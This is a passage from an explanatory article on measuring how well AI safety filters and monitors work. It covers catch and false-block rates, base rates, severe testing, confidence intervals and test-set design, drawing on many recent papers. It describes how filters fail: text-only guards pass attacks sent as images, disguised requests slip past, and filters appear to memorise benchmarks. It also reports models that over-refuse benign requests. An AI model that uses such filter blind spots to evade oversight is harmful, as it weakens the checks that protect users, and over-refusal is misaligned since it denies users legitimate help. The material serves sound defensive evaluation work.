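Zhang and colleagues measure this with discrimination, the catch rate minus the false-block rate. A filter that ignores its input has a discrimination of zero, whether it blocks everything, nothing or a random half. If a separate test had established a catch rate of 80%, the upper bound of 0.3% on the false-block rate would mean a discrimination of at least 79.7 percentage points.

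Testing on benign requests can reveal differences between systems that look equally safe when tested on harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two methods of making a language model resist attacks. Both performed about equally well on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. But when given 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, the model trained with one method refused almost all of them, while the other refused 66%, compared with 53% for the original model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the configuration with the best safety result on Google's Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of benign requests.

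### Controls and severe tests

Laboratories use controls to deal with the same problem. A technician who tests tap water for bacteria also tests a sterile sample, called a negative control, and a sample with bacteria added, called a positive control. If bacteria grow in the sterile sample, something has contaminated the equipment. If nothing grows in the sample with added bacteria, the method can't detect them, and a clean result for the tap water is not evidence that the water is free of bacteria.

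For a safety filter, benign inputs are the negative controls and known harmful inputs are the positive controls. The running example has 1,000 negative controls and no positive ones. (A red team that finds no failures needs a positive control of its own.)

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the general principle behind controls into an account of evidence called severe testing. In its weakest form, the account holds that data are not evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim and had little or no ability to find flaws in it (Mayo, 2018, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*). Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004) gives the positive half of the principle, which is that a test indicates an error is absent if it did not detect the error but very probably would have if the error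 were present.

The 2025 paper turns this into two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would have done less well in the test if it were false. A clean record on 1,000 benign requests meets both conditions for one claim about the filter and neither for another:

- **"The false-block rate is below 0.3%."** If this were false, the test would have produced at least one wrongful block with a probability of about 95% or more. It produced none, so the claim has passed a severe test.
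- **"The catch rate is at least 90%."** If this were false, the clean record would have been exactly as probable as if it were true. The test had no ability to reveal the error.

The claim about the catch rate arguably fails even the first condition. Under Mayo and Aris Spanos's stricter definition, data agree with a claim only if they are more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

Mayo's theory competes with the Bayesian reasoning in the flat-likelihood argument. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each competing hypothesis makes the data. Mayo objects that this ignores how well the test could have exposed a mistake. Under the principle, for example, it doesn't matter whether the experimenters planned their sample size or kept collecting data until they liked the result. Both sides still conclude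 that a clean record on benign inputs is no evidence about the catch rate, Bayesians because the likelihood ratio between any two catch rates is 1, and Mayo because the test had no chance of finding a low catch rate.

### A safe-looking system with an idle filter

A tester who adds harmful inputs can measure the catch rate only by counting how many of them the filter itself catches. Many filters screen inputs to a language model that can also refuse harmful requests, so if the tester counts the model's refusals as catches, a filter that catches nothing can look effective.

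Zhang and colleagues tested three filters in front of models that accept both text and images. If the filter blocks a request, the user gets a fixed refusal message and the request never reaches the model. Otherwise, the model can answer or refuse. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 process only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also processes images. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests through the text channel and again through the image channel. They did the same with 100 ordinary benign requests and 100 difficult benign ones, chosen because they resemble harmful requests.

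| Filter and channel | Harmful requests blocked | Ordinary benign requests blocked | Difficult benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text | 100 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| WildGuard, image | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3, text | 81 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3, image | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text | 99 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
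| GuardReasoner-VL, image | 99 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

WildGuard and the other text-only filter never received the images, so each passed every request in the image channel. WildGuard's wrongful blocks therefore fell from 91 of 200 benign requests on text to none on images. Judged by benign requests alone, it would seem to work far better on images than on text, and far better than GuardReasoner-VL, which wrongly blocked 92 of 200 in the image channel.

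The system as a whole still looked safe with either text-only filter because the model behind it, InternVL3-8B, refused most of the harmful requests itself. Of the 100 harmful requests in the image channel, 91 ended in a refusal, all of them made by the model. With GuardReasoner-VL, all 100 ended in a refusal, and the filter produced 99 of those. The model gave harmful responses to 8% of the requests without any filter and to 7% with WildGuard.

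Pixtral-12B, a less cautious model, gave harmful responses to 60% of the image requests with no filter, 59% with WildGuard, 61% with Llama Guard 3 and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. A company that tested a text-only filter with InternVL3-8B and later switched to Pixtral-12B would have lost most of its protection against such requests, even though the filter had not changed.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated WildGuard's share of all refusals in three settings. In the second and third, the attacker disguised the harmful request and sent it as text. The figures below cover 100 requests, two models and two kinds of disguise.

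| What WildGuard received | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request, which was in the image channel | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The 99% setting can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the original. It can occur in an evaluation if the testing software gives the filter the original by mistake. That error would make the filter look far more effective, since only 1% of requests led to harmful responses in that setting, compared with 25% to 48% when WildGuard received the disguised version.

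The shares show which component refused, not how much harm the filter prevented, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. In the realistic setting with disguised requests, adding WildGuard reduced harmful responses by 9 to 20 percentage points, and the smallest of the four reductions was not statistically significant.

A filter adds protection only against harmful requests that the model would have answered. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures catch rates on 105 such requests. A filter used without further training caught none of them at the strictest limit on wrongful blocks and 68% at the loosest.

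Developers can separate a filter's blocks from the model's refusals without running new tests. Zhang and colleagues did this by counting the stored responses that exactly matched the filter's fixed refusal message.

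## How to read a quiet record from live traffic

Unlike a benign test set, live traffic is unlabelled and includes some harmful messages. An operator can count how many messages the filter blocked, but not how many it should have blocked. A record with few blocks, few complaints and no known incidents could therefore come from a good filter, from harmless users or from a filter that lets nearly everything through. To tell these apart, the operator needs some idea of the base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful.

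### A million messages

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 60% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the benign ones.

| | Filter passes it | Filter blocks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign message** | 998,001 | 999 | 999,000 |
| **Harmful message** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 998,401 | 1,599 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocked 600 of the 1,000 harmful messages. Of the 998,401 messages it passed, 99.96% were safe. Both figures are correct, but the first comes from a row of the table and the second from a column. Someone who confuses them will think the filter misses only four in 10,000 harmful messages, when it actually misses four in ten.

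Statisticians call the share of passed messages that are safe the negative predictive value. The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of blocked messages that are harmful, here 600 of 1,599, or 37.5%. Both follow from Bayes' rule. If π is the base rate, *s* the catch rate and *p* the false-block rate, then

P(benign | passed) = (1 − π)(1 − *p*) / [(1 − π)(1 − *p*) + π(1 − *s*)]

P(harmful | blocked) = π*s* / [π*s* + (1 − π)*p*]

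When π is small, the first formula gives a number close to 1 for any catch rate. Without the filter, 99.9% of the messages that reached the chatbot would have been safe, so the filter raised that share by only 0.06 percentage points, to 99.96%.

| Filter | Harmful messages passed | Share of passed messages that are safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one that passes everything | 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.90% |
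| Catch rate 0%, false-block rate 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Catch rate 60%, false-block rate 0.1% | 400 | 99.96% | 99.86% |
| Catch rate 90%, false-block rate 0.1% | 100 | 99.99% | 99.89% |

The last column shows the accuracy paradox. The running example's filter makes 1,399 errors (999 wrongful blocks and 400 misses), while a useless filter that passes everything makes only 1,000, so the useless filter is more accurate, at 99.9% against 99.86%. A filter is more accurate than one that passes everything only if more than half of its blocks are correct. With 999 wrongful blocks, the example's filter would have to catch all 1,000 harmful messages to meet that condition.

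Accuracy gives this result because it counts a miss and a wrongful block as equally bad. The filter prevents 600 misses but causes 999 wrongful blocks, so it is worth having if a miss does more than about 1.7 times as much damage as a wrongful block. For most harms that people build filters to stop, the ratio is surely much higher.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The base-rate argument entered computer security through work on intrusion detectors, programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 0.002%. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of these records and only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it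 flagged one innocent record in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do, because a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms. Several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than this scenario allowed.

This conclusion applies less directly to a filter that blocks messages automatically. Nobody has to read its 999 wrongful blocks, and they affect only one benign message in 1,000. But Axelsson also calculated the chance that a record is innocent when the detector raises no alarm. He found it close to 100% for any catch rate, because 99.998% of records in the imagined network are innocent before anyone installs a detector. Axelsson called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse", and people commit it when they treat the safety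 of passed traffic as evidence that a filter works.

The same arithmetic applies to programs that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests such detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random hijacked run above a random normal one 87.9% of the time. With its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks, and about 249 when 0.1% were.

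The detector's precision also depended on the kind of benign traffic. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when the other runs were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult cases.

### When silence is evidence against the filter

Suppose a filter in live use has blocked nothing in 100,000 messages. If 0.1% of live messages are harmful, about 100 of these were, and the filter passed them all. The same record on a benign test set would leave the catch rate unknown, because the set contains no harmful messages to catch.

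The rule of three turns this into a limit. The probability that the filter blocks a random message is

P(blocked) = π*s* + (1 − π)*p*

After *n* messages without a block, this probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The harmful part, π*s*, can't be larger than the whole, so

*s* ≤ 3 / (*n*π)

The denominator, *n*π, is the expected number of harmful messages. If that number is 100 and the filter has blocked nothing, its catch rate is at most about 3%, and this limit falls as more messages pass without a block. A filter with a catch rate of 60% would have blocked about 60 of the harmful messages, plus some benign ones.

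The base rate determines how strong this evidence is.

| Base rate | Harmful messages expected in 100,000 | Upper limit on the catch rate after no blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 30% |
| 0.001% | 1 | none |

With a base rate of 0.001%, there is a 37% chance that the 100,000 messages include no harmful ones, in which case even a perfect filter would block nothing. The lack of blocks is therefore almost no evidence about the catch rate. The operator would need more than 300,000 messages without a block to rule out a perfect filter, and a million to rule out catch rates above 30%.

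If the base rate is unknown, the filter's silence limits only the product of the base rate and the catch rate, π*s*, which is at most 0.003%. Either harmful messages are very rare or the filter misses nearly all of them. The catch rate can be 60% or higher only if no more than 0.005% of the traffic is harmful, or one message in 20,000. Even a rough lower limit on the base rate gives an upper limit on the catch rate. If at least 0.05% of messages are harmful, for example, the catch rate is at most 6%.

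The calculation also assumes that harmful messages arrive independently. If five people sent all 100, each repeating one trick, the messages are closer to five tests than to 100. Five misses in a row only put the catch rate below about 45%.

If a filter normally blocks some messages, it is easy to detect when it stops blocking any. The running example's filter blocks about one message in 625, so if it were working properly, the chance of it blocking nothing in 1,900 messages would be less than 5%. An alarm set at that point would catch a disconnected filter quickly. It would take longer to catch a filter that had stopped blocking harmful messages but still blocked benign ones at the old rate, which is 999 in every million messages.

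A fall in the number of blocks is harder to interpret than no blocks at all, as it was with the 85% drop in Fable 5's biology fallbacks. In live traffic, a change in the base rate could also explain the fall. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new Anthropic filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on production traffic. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with a reported 0.38% for an earlier version. They treat the drop as a reduction in wrongful flags, which is plausible for such a rare kind of request, but the two flag rates alone can't establish it because neither is a base rate.

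### Published rates of harmful traffic

Operators can look for a base rate in published figures from companies and researchers, but these range from several per cent to a few in 100,000. Much of the variation comes from differences in what each source counted and whose traffic it used.

Research datasets give the highest rates of harmful prompts. ToxicChat consists of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demonstration and that human reviewers then labelled. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, roughly 7% of the prompts in its test set are toxic. In XSTest, 200 of the 450 prompts (44%) are unsafe, but the researchers who wrote them by hand chose that proportion, so it is not an estimate of how common unsafe prompts are in live traffic.

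With the same catch rate and false-block rate, the running example's filter would have a precision of 99.8% on XSTest's mixture, 97.8% on ToxicChat's, and 37.5% in the million messages. A precision figure from a test set therefore can't be applied to live traffic.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict that an AI agent is about to do something unethical. It calculates precision at a base rate meant to be realistic. The rate it uses, 8%, is a figure for malicious user queries, and the paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. It counts a monitor as informative if the miss rate is at most 25% and the precision is at least 70%. None of the models it tested achieved the balance it considers necessary for real use. A monitor that just met both limits would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%, and at a base rate of 0.1% its precision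 would fall to 2.6%.

People who try out a public demonstration also behave differently from ordinary users. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from two such sites. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and tend to begin with adversarial and explicit prompts. A single automatic classifier produced the collection's harm labels, so its mistakes affect any rate calculated from them.

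OpenAI has published much lower rates from ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), had a language model grade samples of real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the grader found disallowed sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 responses, harassment in 63.4, help with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 and disallowed self-harm content in 3.7.

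These are rates of harmful outputs, so they leave out every harmful request that the model refused. They are a reasonable base rate for a new filter that checks ChatGPT's responses, but too low for one that checks users' messages. The sample also excludes business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, users who opted out of sharing their data, and temporary chats, which someone with harmful intentions has an obvious reason to prefer.

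The rates also changed over time. The rate of hateful content went from 11.4 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 with the next three models. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. A base rate measured in spring may be wrong by a factor of two or three by autumn.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how often messages and users show signs of distress. A filter might send such messages to a safer model instead of blocking them. An estimated 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rates per user were higher, with about 0.15% of people active in a given week showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showing possible signs of psychosis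 or mania. Anyone who uses such a figure has to match its unit, messages or users, to the unit the filter judges.

With these rates, the same silence can mean very different things for different harms.

| What the source counted | Rate | Who or what did the labelling | Limit on the catch rate after no blocks in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts in ToxicChat | about 7% | people | 0.04% |
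| Sexual content in GPT-5.4's responses | 0.11% | a language model | 2.7% |
| Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts | 0.05% | OpenAI's own detection system | 6% |
| Violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.4's responses | 0.016% | a language model | 19% |
| Self-harm content in GPT-5.4's responses | 0.0037% | a language model | 81% |

An operator without private data could estimate a base rate from public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had OpenAI's recent models write new responses to about 100,000 of the conversations and compared the rates of undesirable behaviour with those in ChatGPT. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the ChatGPT rates. If an estimated base rate of 0.1% were 11 times too high, the upper limit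 on the filter's catch rate after 100,000 messages without a flag would rise from 3% to 33%. It is therefore sensible to use the lowest base rate that seems credible.

### A base rate measured by the filter

The most convenient way to measure harmful traffic is to count what the filter catches. In the running example, staff who read all 1,599 blocked messages would find 600 harmful ones and might report a base rate of 0.06%. The true rate is 0.1%, and the missing part is exactly what the filter missed. If they then used their 600 as the total number of harmful messages, they would calculate a catch rate of 100%. Any filter would get the same score, however many messages it missed, as long as it caught at least one. The 600 are useful only as a minimum. (Finding the other 400 requires a sample of the traffic that the filter passed.)

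A second classifier helps only if its mistakes differ from the filter's. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) used one classifier both to block harmful content and to score the results, and it acknowledges that any blind spot in the classifier would affect both.

Measured rates can also be too high. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis and a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, it will report at least five times the true rate. OpenAI compares this problem in its own figures to screening for a rare disease and warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. The wording of a question can also inflate a rate. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a system in which Claude reads conversations and answers researchers' questions about them. When a question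 requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it names one even where nothing went wrong, so the results overstate harm.

Counts of banned accounts are even less useful for estimating a base rate. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Later updates reported 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). More misuse, better detection, stricter enforcement or more users could each have contributed to the nearly eightfold increase between the last two periods. The counts cover only the accounts that Anthropic detected, and the page doesn't give the total number of accounts.

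### Few complaints and few incidents

Complaints can reveal wrongful blocks, but they rarely reveal harmful use that a filter missed. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. Only banned users can appeal, so the number of appeals would be about the same whether Anthropic had missed a thousand harmful accounts or a million.

Appeals are a poor measure even of wrongful bans. Users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans, and about 11% of those appeals succeeded. If all the bans that weren't appealed were correct, Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million.

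A lack of incidents is better evidence, because a miss can cause an incident. But the operator hears of one only if the model answers the harmful request, the user acts on the answer, somebody notices the harm, and somebody traces it back to the chatbot. Suppose this happens for one miss in 1,000. The running example's filter misses 400 harmful messages in a million, so the operator would expect to hear of 0.4 incidents and would have a 67% chance of hearing of none. With no filter, the operator would expect to hear of one incident and would still have a 37% chance of hearing of none.

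The absence of incidents is therefore about 1.8 times as likely with the filter as without it. An operator who was 90% sure the filter was working, and otherwise suspected it was passing everything, should become about 94% sure. If one miss in 100 led to a known incident, the ratio would be about 400, which is strong evidence that the filter works. Operators seldom know what share of misses lead to known incidents, and for harms such as fraud against strangers it is probably very low.

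A small trial is even weaker evidence about rare and serious harms. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million. The chance is about 10%, yet a service that handles 100 million conversations would have about ten such failures on average. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds that behaviour nobody saw in development is likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

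## How to measure misses with known harmful inputs

A tester can estimate a filter's miss rate by running it on a set of inputs known to be harmful and measuring the share it lets through. This doesn't require knowing the base rate of harmful inputs. Most of the work is in building the set. Before the first run, the tester has to define harm, collect and label cases without using the filter, and decide how many cases are enough.

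### Define harm

The definition of harm can change a miss rate more than the choice of filter does. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 filters on 79,331 texts. One filter, Qwen Guard, can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". They counted "controversial" as a block, which gave Qwen Guard a catch rate of 84.0%, the highest of the 14. If they had counted it as a pass, Qwen Guard would have ranked tenth, with a catch rate of 46.8%.

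Many of the labels also depended on a cut-off. About 85% of the texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, which comes with automatic toxicity scores, and the researchers labelled a text harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the test set would have been labelled harmful, and with 0.7, only 24.5%. Qwen Guard caught 71.2% of the harmful texts at the 0.3 cut-off and 92.3% at 0.7, probably because the texts still labelled harmful at 0.7 are more blatant.

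### Collect and label cases without the filter

The filter's log of blocked inputs is a poor source of test cases, just as it is a poor measure of the base rate. Other links between the filter and the test set are harder to notice.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,100 harmful medical queries without using a filter. Language models generated candidates, and people with medical backgrounds reviewed them over several rounds, removing those that were implausible, duplicated or too explicit and rewriting the rest. About 40% of the final queries are framed as professional requests, such as research for a toxicology report. Removing the overly explicit queries probably made the set harder than a random sample of harmful medical questions.

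*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relied more on automatic labels. Three language models voted on whether each of 1,993 prompts was safe. If no model in the majority could quote text from the prompt to support its vote, people labelled the prompt instead. One voter was a Qwen model, and three of the 18 filters tested were versions of Qwen3Guard, so that voter and those filters could make the same mistakes. The majority vote reduces that risk, because no single model can decide a label.

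A filter may also have seen the test cases in training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its filter missed 4 of 4,417 (0.09%) Russian prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions. At least 27.1% of the set overlaps the filter's training data. The known overlap can't explain the low miss rate by itself, since the rate would be only about 0.12% on the cases with no known overlap, even if all four misses were among them. However, the filter missed about 12% of the same attacks in English, so the 0.09% rate is weak evidence about attacks that differ from the Russian set.

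To get a cleaner measurement, the developers set aside another 156 attacks before development began. They ran these once, after the filter was final.

### Choose the number of cases

The rule of three applies to misses as it does to wrongful blocks. A tester needs 299 harmful cases with no misses to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. A tester who allows for a few misses needs more cases.

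| Misses allowed | Cases to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before the test. Suppose a tester plans for 299 cases but extends the test to 473 after seeing one miss. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% would pass under this flexible plan about 7.6% of the time, instead of the 5% that the table allows.

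### Run the test and report an interval

The filter should run with the same threshold, instructions and surrounding software as in real use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tried seven sets of instructions with five filters. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's changed by only one percentage point.

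Only blocks by the filter itself count as catches, and the tester has to decide in advance how to count outputs that contain no verdict. In Young's test, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B wrongly allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts and correctly refused 49.9%, which leaves about 38% with neither verdict. Sometimes it answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. If the surrounding software blocks everything that the filter doesn't mark as safe, the miss rate is 12.5%. If the software passes everything that the filter doesn't mark as unsafe, the miss rate is about 50%. Harsh and colleagues excluded outputs with errors, which can hide such misses.

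Suppose a filter misses 12 of 300 harmful inputs. The estimated miss rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from 2.1% to 6.9% by the two-sided exact method. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the general formula. For *x* misses in *n* cases, the limits are the rates *L* and *U* that satisfy

P(*x* or more misses | *L*) = 0.025

P(*x* or fewer misses | *U*) = 0.025

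In this example, 12 or more misses would be unlikely if the true miss rate were below 2.1%, and 12 or fewer would be unlikely if it were above 6.9%. If live traffic included 1,000 harmful messages of the same kind, the filter would miss about 40, though any number from 21 to 69 would be compatible with the interval.

Small sets give much wider intervals. Anthropic's Claude Code classifier missed 9 of 52 real dangerous actions, which gives an interval for the miss rate from about 8% to 30%.

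### When a clean sheet is strong evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a tester can learn from a test with no failures. In Kaur's analysis, each trial is a prompt to a language model and each failure is a harmful output. The same formulas apply to a filter, with each trial being a harmful input and each failure a miss.

AdvBench is a widely used collection of 520 harmful prompts. A filter that misses 0.1% of harmful prompts would have a 59.4% chance of catching all 520. If it missed 1%, the chance would be only 0.5%.

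Kaur also compares two hypotheses, one with an unacceptable failure rate *m*₁ and one with an acceptable rate *m*₀. A clean sheet in *n* trials favours the acceptable rate by a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₁)]ⁿ

Zero misses in 520 trials is only 1.3 times as likely with a miss rate of 0.05% as with one of 0.1%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should become about 56% sure of the lower one. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, the ratio is 13.7, and the same person should become 93% sure of the lower one. A filter with a 1% miss rate would miss about five of 520 inputs on average, so zero misses would be surprising. At 0.1%, the average would be about half a miss.

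Kaur adds that with 520 trials and an unacceptable rate of 1%, seeing no misses provides 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing one. Both results favour the lower rate, because one miss is still far fewer than the five that a 1% rate predicts. By Kaur's formulas, a single miss favours the higher rate but is weaker evidence than no misses only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

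The table below gives the number of clean trials each claim requires when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate. The last three columns are from Kaur. The 10% column applies the same formulas to a higher rate.

| Claim after a clean sheet | Unacceptable rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence favours the lower rate by 2 to 1 | 13 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The unacceptable rate would give a clean sheet less than 5% of the time | 29 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
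| The evidence favours the lower rate by 10 to 1 | 43 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The evidence favours the lower rate by 100 to 1 | 86 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A tester can report an upper bound on the miss rate after any number of trials, though the bound may be too high to be useful.

The right row depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a company thinks its filter is equally likely to be good or bad, and that installing a bad one would be 100 times as bad as delaying a good one. It should then require odds of 100 to 1 that the filter is good, which takes 915 clean cases if the unacceptable rate is 1%.

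The test becomes impractical for very low miss rates. If a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials and the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, a result with no misses favours half that rate over the rate itself by less than 2 to 1. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and look for other evidence.

This limit matters less for filters than for the models behind them, because most filters in published tests miss at least several per cent of harmful inputs. A filter that misses 10% of harmful inputs would almost certainly miss at least one of a hundred well-chosen cases. The number of cases therefore often matters less than whether they are independent and resemble the inputs the filter will receive.

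Comparing two filters takes more cases than setting a limit on one filter's miss rate. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% requires about 3,679 cases per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the usual approximation, distinguishing 10% from 5% takes about 340 per system. A tester can often use fewer cases by running both filters on the same ones and analysing only those on which they disagree, as Young did.

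### Twenty-five versions of one trick

The sample sizes given so far assume independent cases, but testers often write one attack and then produce many variants of it. If the filter misses one variant, it will probably miss others, so each new variant adds less information than a new attack would.

The standard correction, which Kaur recommends, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

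Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between results within a cluster. The effective sample size is the total number of cases divided by the design effect. With 25 variants of each attack and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the total number of cases.

Suppose the 300 harmful inputs consist of 12 attacks with 25 variants each. If the correlation between results for variants of the same attack is 0.1, the 300 inputs provide about as much information as 88 independent cases. If the filter caught all 300, the upper bound on its miss rate would then be about 3.4% instead of 1%. If it missed 12, the interval for the miss rate would widen from 2.1–6.9% to roughly 1.5–10%. These are approximations, and Kaur advises using a statistical model of the clusters for a published interval.

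As the tester writes more variants and *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by *r*. Only finding new attacks can raise that limit. For 12 attacks and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 120, however many variants the tester writes.

Repeated runs on the same input also form a cluster. Kaur cites a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. For 4 of those prompts, Anthropic's evaluation scored at least one response as more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts. The published figures don't give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful. A developer who runs a filter several times on each input has to say whether the miss rate counts inputs or runs.

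### Familiar prompts and new ones

Young tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These accuracy figures cover benign and harmful prompts together. About 38% of the public prompts were benign, compared with about 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A filter that passes nearly everything would therefore be less accurate on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts.

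We can calculate approximate catch rates from Young's other results. The ranges below account for every possible result on the ten new benign prompts.

| Filter | Accuracy, public to new | Catch rate on public prompts | Catch rate on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% to 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
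| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

(The calculation uses the paper's totals of 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts. These fit its results, although the rows of its dataset table add up to 610 benign prompts.)

Qwen3Guard-8B's collapse is far larger than the new set's margin of error of about 8 points, so it is real. But LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy with little or no change in its catch rate. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's catch rate may not have fallen at all, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. Young suggests that Granite may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B where new attacks are likely. The new prompts partly support that, but a small drop is not a good reason to choose a filter that scored poorly to begin with.

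Memorisation is one possible cause of Qwen3Guard-8B's fall. Developers collect training data from the internet and from public datasets, so a filter may have learned the exact prompts in a benchmark. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* documents overlap between an Nvidia filter's training data, which came partly from the public collection Aegis-2.0, and that collection's test cases. The filter ranked first of 15 on Aegis-2.0 prompts but much lower on several other tests.

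Young acknowledges that the study can't prove memorisation. The new prompts were also harder, because many presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. Some of the labels are debatable, so a filter that allows a prompt labelled harmful may be right. One example of a prompt that filters are supposed to refuse asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which is a reasonable question for anyone trying to prevent it. Another asks about the process for accessing a vendor database.

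A filter may miss new harmful prompts because it has only memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder to recognise. To find out which, a tester could write new prompts that match the old ones in topic, style and directness. If the filter catches far fewer of these, it has probably memorised the old ones. If it catches as many but still misses disguised requests, it probably never learned to recognise the disguise.

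### Tests that measure both errors
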